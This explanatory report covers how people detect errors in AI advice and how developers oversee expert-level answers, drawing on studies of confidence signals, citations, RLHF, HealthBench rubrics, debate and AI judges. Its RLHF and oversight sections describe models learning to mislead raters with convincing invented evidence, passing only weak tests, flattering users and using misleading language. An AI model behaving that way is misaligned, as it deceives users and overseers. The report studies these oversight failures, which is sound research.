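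A shorter warning unexpectedly led pupils at a Tokyo secondary school to seek more help while using a tutoring program. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief report the experiment, conducted in the fall of 2025 with 252 seventh-graders, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*. The pupils practiced solving pairs of linear equations with hints and feedback from a cartoon fox named Maddox. A randomly chosen group saw a pop-up message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw a message asking them to read his guidance carefully.

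| | Told that Maddox could make mistakes | Told to read carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Hints requested per step | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| Errors per step | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Pupils who had read that Maddox was fallible asked him for 45% more hints. The groups did not differ significantly in number of errors or time taken. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned pupils may have wanted more hints to clarify guidance they weren't sure about, or may have become more aware of their own uncertainty. Some may have relied too much on the hints.

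Maddox never made a mistake, because the researchers had written all his hints and feedback in advance. The experiment therefore shows that a warning can change how pupils behave, but not whether it helps them catch errors. Many pupils also missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so it isn't known whether the extra hints helped pupils learn. When a tutor does make mistakes, asking it for another hint is a poor way to check one that a pupil doubts.

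### Confidence shown for each answer

Doubt is more useful when a chatbot expresses it selectively. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and hedges 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It will then hedge 220 answers, of which 30 (14%) are wrong. Of the other 780, only 20 (under 3%) are wrong. A user with time to check a fifth of the answers could start with the hedged ones. If the chatbot hedged all 1,000, 5% of the hedged answers would be wrong, and the hedging wouldn't help the user choose which to check.

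The best evidence that people can use a signal of the model's confidence comes from Steyvers's experiments. When an answer's wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more cautious. UC Irvine presented such wording as a way to help users gauge accuracy.

A display of a model's confidence is useful only to the extent that the confidence tracks whether its answers are right. For the models Steyvers and colleagues tested, internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with a d′ of about 1.0 (converted here from the published scores), compared with about 0.3 for people reading the explanations. A user who relied only on an accurate display of that confidence could therefore have done much better than those readers, but would still have missed many errors. Newer models' confidence may be a better or worse guide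 to their accuracy.

A chatbot's stated confidence may also differ from its internal confidence. In John and colleagues' legal test, all three chatbots gave very high confidence ratings to some of their wrong verdicts. A user who relied on those ratings would have trusted verdicts that needed checking.

Developers have written rules on how their models should express doubt. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document from May 2024 on how its models should behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model that hedged everything could therefore never achieve the best outcome. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has. On medical, legal and financial questions, it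 favors frank advice suited to the person's situation over advice made vague by fear of liability. Both companies revise these documents, which don't show how well the models follow them.

### Sources the user can open

Links to sources let people check an answer. In the main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 American adults answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to real web pages, both, or neither. The d′ values in the table are derived from the study's results and were not part of the study itself.

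| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a trial run got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Sources helped people discriminate better, so they rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones. Explanations mostly made people accept more answers, both right and wrong.

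Even with sources, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants didn't open a single link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. They also spent about twice as long on the question. Most of them still gave the wrong answer in these cases, even though the linked pages were mostly accurate.

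The best design depends on how accurate the AI is. When Theta was right half the time, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and explanations. If they behaved the same way with a system that was right 95% of the time, they would get about 71% right with sources alone and 77% with both. Sources alone give better results only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, people who see only sources lose more by rejecting right answers than they gain by catching wrong ones.

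These were also good sources. A citation that seems to support a wrong answer could do harm, and a study of doctors suggests how much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering alone, they saw an answer from an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer, regardless of whether they agreed with that answer, and could then change their own answer.

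The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The table shows what they did when the AI could have improved or worsened the result.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: took the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

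When a citation seemed to support the AI, physicians were more willing to follow it whether it was right or wrong. This seems to reflect a greater readiness to accept advice, which had some basis because the AI's wrong answers lacked support more often than its right ones. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. At least two of the three found no supporting citation for 38 of the AI's answers, which included 13 of its 24 wrong answers and 25 of its 168 right ones. Treating a lack of support as a sign of error would therefore catch 54% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flag 15% of the right ones, giving a d′ of about 1.1 (calculated here from the published percentages).

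Checking whether a citation supports the answer is worthwhile, but it fails badly when the source itself seems to back a mistake. Laypeople would probably find it harder than dermatologists to tell whether a medical paper supports a claim. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations, so we can't tell how much of the benefit or harm came from the citations. Physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it.

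### Help from a second model

A second model that criticizes the first one's answer might also help. A limited search in October 2026 found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tested this with lay users of AI advice. The closest study, *Hybrid Intelligence for Logical Fallacy Detection* (Kutepova and Al-Khatib, 2025), compared people who judged a series of statements alone with people who could get hints and clarifications from a chatbot based on ChatGPT. The group with the chatbot was significantly better at detecting fallacies.

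A fallacy is a flaw in an argument's reasoning, so a hint may be enough for a reader to see it. But when one model makes a false claim about a drug or a statute and another objects, a layperson may have no way to tell which is right. Goldman originally described this problem with two experts who disagree. Showing both sides can still help, as it did when Sekwenz and colleagues gave people arguments for and against several legal provisions.

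### Errors that show on the page

Some wrong answers contradict themselves, which a reader can notice without knowing the subject. One question put to Theta's users was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The wrong answer was yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half.

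In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained this sort of contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Because only three explanations contradicted themselves, part of this gap could be due to differences between the questions. Still, most people overlooked the contradiction or didn't let it change their minds.

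Length may be part of the reason. All of Theta's explanations were under 180 words, and the researchers expect contradictions to be harder to spot in long or technical answers. Li and colleagues found that learners detected errors involving logical fallacies better when the chatbot gave shorter replies. Steyvers's long explanations raised people's trust without improving their judgment, so there is some reason to ask a chatbot for a brief answer. However, shorter replies did not lead Li's learners to consult other resources more often, and a short answer can be false without contradicting itself.

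### Checking an answer with numbers

A learner can sometimes test an answer's general claim about quantities by making up an example and doing the arithmetic. The student who asked a chatbot about her p-value of 0.03 might read that there is a 3% chance that no effect exists. Her textbook says that if there were no effect, results at least as extreme as hers would turn up 3% of the time. She can't tell whether the two statements mean the same thing, so she works out what each would imply for 1,000 imaginary studies.

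She supposes that 900 of the studies test something that has no effect and 100 test something that does. By the textbook's definition, 3% of the 900, or 27, will have a p-value of 0.03 or less. She guesses that 60 of the other 100 will too. That makes 87 such results, and 27 of them, or 31%, come from the 900 studies of something that has no effect. If the chatbot's answer were right, the share would be about 3%.

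She then changes the mix of studies, but still assumes that 60% of real effects produce a low p-value:

| Studies with no effect | Studies with a real effect | Low p-values with no effect | Low p-values with a real effect | Share of low p-values with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 15 | 300 | 5% |
| 900 | 100 | 27 | 60 | 31% |
| 990 | 10 | 30 | 6 | 83% |

The textbook's statement holds in every row, because about 3% of the studies with no effect have a low p-value in each one. The chatbot's answer was about the share in the last column, which ranges from 5% to 83% depending on how many of the studies test a real effect. She can't work out that number from her p-value. She has therefore used a textbook definition and some division to find that the chatbot's answer must be wrong.

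Her choice of numbers matters, though. If she had tried only an even split and assumed that every real effect produces a low p-value, she would have counted 15 results with no effect and 500 with one. The share with no effect would have been 15 out of 515, or 2.9%, and the chatbot's answer would have seemed correct. Similarly, a pupil with a faulty rule for subtracting negative numbers can get test questions right if the numbers happen to suit the rule.

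An extreme case is harder to pass by luck. If none of 1,000 studies tests a real effect, about 30 will still have a p-value of 0.03 or less, and the chance that no effect exists will be 100% for each of them.

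## Who can oversee expert-level advice?

A user who doubts an answer can open a source or work through an example, but a company that trains a chatbot has to judge huge numbers of answers on every subject people ask about. It relies partly on raters, people it pays or asks to score answers. A rater scoring an answer about a rash may know no more than the patient. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided.

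### How training on ratings works

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes in three steps. First, people score a sample of a language model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgments, because people are too slow and expensive to score every answer that training produces. Finally, the language model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

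When raters choose between two answers, A and B, the reward model usually learns a score r for each, such that

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The formula for this percentage doesn't include whether either answer is true, so if two answers differ only in that one is false, and raters can't tell, they will choose each half the time and the reward model will learn to score them equally.

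Readers' approval can be a weak reward for accuracy. In Shekar's medical experiment, readers called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. If a developer rewarded a model for such approvals, correcting a bad answer would raise its chance of approval by only 8 percentage points. In general, this gain is the share of bad answers that raters reject minus the share of good answers they reject. The same readers approved only 81% of the doctors' replies, which were harder to understand, so clearer writing could have raised approval more than greater medical accuracy.

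Raters also have preferences that training can pick up. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in one collection of ratings received scores across the entire scale. Such noise averages out over many ratings, but a preference that most raters share does not. Sharma and colleagues found that raters tend to favor answers that match a user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes when a bias in the ratings carries over to the trained model.

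### Raters who became easier to mislead

Wen and colleagues tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used two small models, both now long out of date. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the story and three minutes to decide which option was right. The other model wrote programs for difficult problems. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

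For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because raters in a pilot study had each written only two or three simple tests.

| Wrong answers that raters accepted | Before training | After training |
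|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved their answers more often. In the first row, raters ended up misjudging 58.5% of all the answers, which is worse than a coin toss.

With the Chatbot Arena reward, approvals rose by 9.4 percentage points and rating errors by 7.4. We can estimate from these figures that, if about half of the answers were right both before and after training, raters accepted roughly 17 points more of the wrong answers but only 2 points more of the right ones. They therefore became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more trusting.

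Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. But its wrong programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test a rater had written. In the story task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers.

This experiment became a standard example of what RLHF can do, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut each story to under 500 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average length. This left 86% to 88% of the examples without enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story. Under those conditions, the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly,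 though it could still learn to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena reward with full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference. They did not repeat the part with human raters or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

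Wen's team replied on LessWrong, where a version of the critique was posted as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that hiding the story from the reward model imitated real raters, who have no time to check a long text. That fairly describes raters who can't check an answer at all, but most raters catch some errors, so the experiment is better evidence about an extreme case than about ordinary training. The finding that people accepted more of these models' wrong answers still stands, whatever caused the models to behave that way.

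*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with different tasks. After a model was trained on feedback, the share of its answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. The model also used more misleading language, including weasel words and true statements that give a false impression.

### Asking experts what a good answer contains

Experts can't read every answer a model gives in training, but they can write down in advance what a good answer should include. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 medical conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The doctors wrote a list of criteria, or rubric, for each conversation. Each criterion adds points for something desirable, such as a warning to seek emergency care, or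 subtracts them for something harmful. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checks which criteria an answer meets.

Doctors often disagree about how to apply these criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two doctors judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The doctors said "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. By this report's calculation, the doctors' agreement after correcting for chance was just under 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement.

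The identity of the doctor explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so differences in strictness between doctors were not the main cause of disagreement. About 82% of the variation came from neither the doctor nor the criterion. The odds that doctors disagreed more than doubled when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked relevant information, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases might therefore help, but Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that ambiguous or missing information accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

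Part of the problem is how the criteria are worded. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that an answer "appropriately recommends urgent care", which leaves the hard part, deciding what is appropriate, to whoever applies it. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test, objects that HealthBench did not require its doctors to link their criteria to medical evidence or explain how they weighted them.

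A rubric may also ask for more than a good doctor would say. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese test with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each. Doctors answered 285 of the cases, and other doctors found that these answers met only 34% of the criteria. The average answer probably didn't leave out two thirds of what the patient needed. Many of the doctors who answered were still in training, and they may have kept to what they thought mattered most, while a long answer that mentions everything can score higher.

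The same problem affects the claim that AI models outscore doctors on HealthBench. OpenAI itself cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. Because longer answers can sway an automated grader, a later version for clinicians, HealthBench Professional, adjusts scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

Experts may also be unable to put everything they know into a rubric. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave people with no experience tutoring mathematics one of several guides to answering pupils' mistakes. One guide came from interviews with expert tutors. GPT-4o wrote another after reading examples of how expert and novice tutors had replied to pupils. People who used GPT-4o's guide wrote replies that scored closer to the experts' own. GPT-4o also scored the replies, which could have favored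 its own guide, though experienced tutors rated a sample to check the method.

Even so, expert input seems to improve training. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports that models trained with doctor-revised rubrics mostly scored higher than models trained with machine-drafted ones. But doctors' time is expensive. For Zheng and colleagues' test, doctors needed eight to 16 hours to write each case and two to four to check it, a total of at least 34,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues put the cost at about 1.6 million yuan, or less than 50 yuan per hour, but it would be far higher in a country where doctors earn more.

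### Giving non-experts some help

Developers could instead keep ordinary raters and help them judge. Bowman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* with a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the non-experts who supervise it but less than the experts who can score the result. The non-experts use the help being tested, and researchers judge how well it worked by comparing the results with answers that experts consider correct.

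Bowman's participants answered exam questions from many fields and questions about stories too long to read in the time they had. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. With its help, they did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the model alone.

Experiments by Bean, Steyvers and Fernandes showed that people who work with a model don't always improve on it. Sandwiching can reveal such failures, but only while some experts know more than the model and can score the result.

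In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a non-expert decides between them. This is meant to help the judge notice false claims they would have missed alone, because the opposing model can expose them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the human judges could not read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

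The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see whether a quotation was genuine. A patient has no such check when two models disagree about a drug. Debate has also failed on a similar task. In Parrish and colleagues' *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people who saw one argument for each of two answers did about as well as people who saw no arguments. This may be partly because the debaters could not respond to each other.

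*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports a more recent experiment using factual claims closer to the questions people really ask, on subjects such as COVID-19. People who heard two models argue opposite sides judged the claims more accurately than those who talked to a single AI adviser, by up to about 10 percentage points. Debate helped people who already held mainstream views more than it helped skeptics. But a single adviser who may be wrong is a weak comparison, and neither this result nor Sekwenz's similar one on legal advice shows that debate would make a layperson as accurate as an expert.

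A model can also write a critique of an answer's faults. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that a model trained to write such critiques found more errors in code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported errors that did not exist. A programmer can run the code to see which complaints are real, but a rater without medical training has to take a critique of medical advice on trust. Wen and colleagues add that researchers have seldom tested such methods on the subtle, misleading errors that raters most need help with.

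Experts can benefit from help too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to judge AI answers about papers they had written. The scientists readily noticed answers that were wrong or incomplete. A list of 20 types of error then seemed to help them find problems they had overlooked, such as faulty citations and subtle fabrications. The study had no comparison group, so some scientists might have found these errors just by rereading the answers.

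### Letting AI do the judging

An AI judge can mark thousands of answers overnight, but its usefulness depends mainly on whether it marks them as an expert would. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with medical experts on 743 answers to open exam questions. Both had the official answers. The judge's agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.65. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.92 on a small set of shared questions, after the researchers had removed one expert who often differed from the rest.

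The published totals make it possible to work out the judge's catch rate:

| | AI judge accepted | AI judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accepted (220 answers) | about 187 | about 33 |
| Experts rejected (523 answers) | about 83 | about 440 |

The judge caught about 84% of the answers that experts considered wrong and rejected about 15% of those they considered right. Its d′ of about 2.0 is far better than the 0.5 of Shekar's lay readers, who had no official answer to compare with.

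A senior physician reviewed cases in which the judge and the experts disagreed, and found that the judge relied heavily on how much an answer overlapped with the official one and often missed errors elsewhere in the text. A reply that named the right disease and then added a false statement about it could therefore pass. Training a model against this judge would do little to discourage such statements.

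On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. That standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because doctors often disagree there. When experts disagree, as Chi's two trained annotators did about endorsement, high agreement with them can't show that a judge is right.

### Experts on their own questions

Overseeing expert-level advice may require more specialized knowledge than a degree in the field provides. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to produce a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

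They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem without help. One had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". A reader who hadn't spent months on the same question might have accepted that conclusion more easily.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. There were also only two papers, although a third run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because blind peer review also has problems. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the organizers twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have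 rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers have already passed peer review elsewhere.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same faults as the researchers did. But they listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but neither paper deserved acceptance, so it is unknown how often it would reject a good one.

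Careful expert review is also slow. Each review took an expert days, which is one reason the study covered only two papers. Few people can do this work for any given question, and they are often busy trying to answer that question themselves.

### Checking results instead of opinions

Outcomes can sometimes show whether AI advice was good when raters can't tell. In Bastani's trial, an exam without AI revealed a loss that students' own ratings had missed. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct instead of seeming correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

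The outcome has to be hard to fake, though. Wen's programming model was also rewarded for an outcome, passing two simple tests. In one case, its program passed all the tests a rater had written but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but usually failed the rater's first test. A tutor rewarded for practice scores might similarly learn to give away answers.

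Better measures of whether advice worked tend to take time. A developer could reward an AI tutor for its pupils' exam scores, but those come months later and also depend on teachers, families and the pupils themselves. Only a large randomized trial could isolate the tutor's effect, and the developer might have replaced the model by the time the trial ended. Much legal and emotional advice never has a clear outcome.

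Mathematics allows a quicker check. Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a small, well-tested program then verifies that every step follows from the one before. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

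Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. Someone who knows the subject still has to check whether this statement means what the manuscript claims and whether the result is interesting. Very little advice can be written as a formal proof. A program could verify the arithmetic behind a dose of medicine, but it couldn't prove that the patient had described their symptoms correctly or that the drug was a good choice.

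### Requiring a licensed professional

Lawmakers can decide who has to approve advice before it reaches anyone. Illinois did this for therapy in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. A licensed professional must conduct any therapy offered to the public in the state, including through AI. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and for support such as keeping records, but they need the client's consent to use it with a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. They must review and approve any treatment plan AI drafts before using it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

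The act requires a review but can't ensure that the reviewer notices mistakes. The dermatologists in Chanda's study often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one. A therapist who approves treatment plans all day could become even less careful.

Review makes the therapist accountable, because a client harmed by a bad plan can complain to the licensing authority. But review also takes up professionals' time, as the tutors' checks did in the LearnLM trial. Someone who can't find or afford a therapist may turn to a general chatbot instead. The act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, but it is less clear how it applies to a chatbot that people use as a therapist when nobody advertises it as one.
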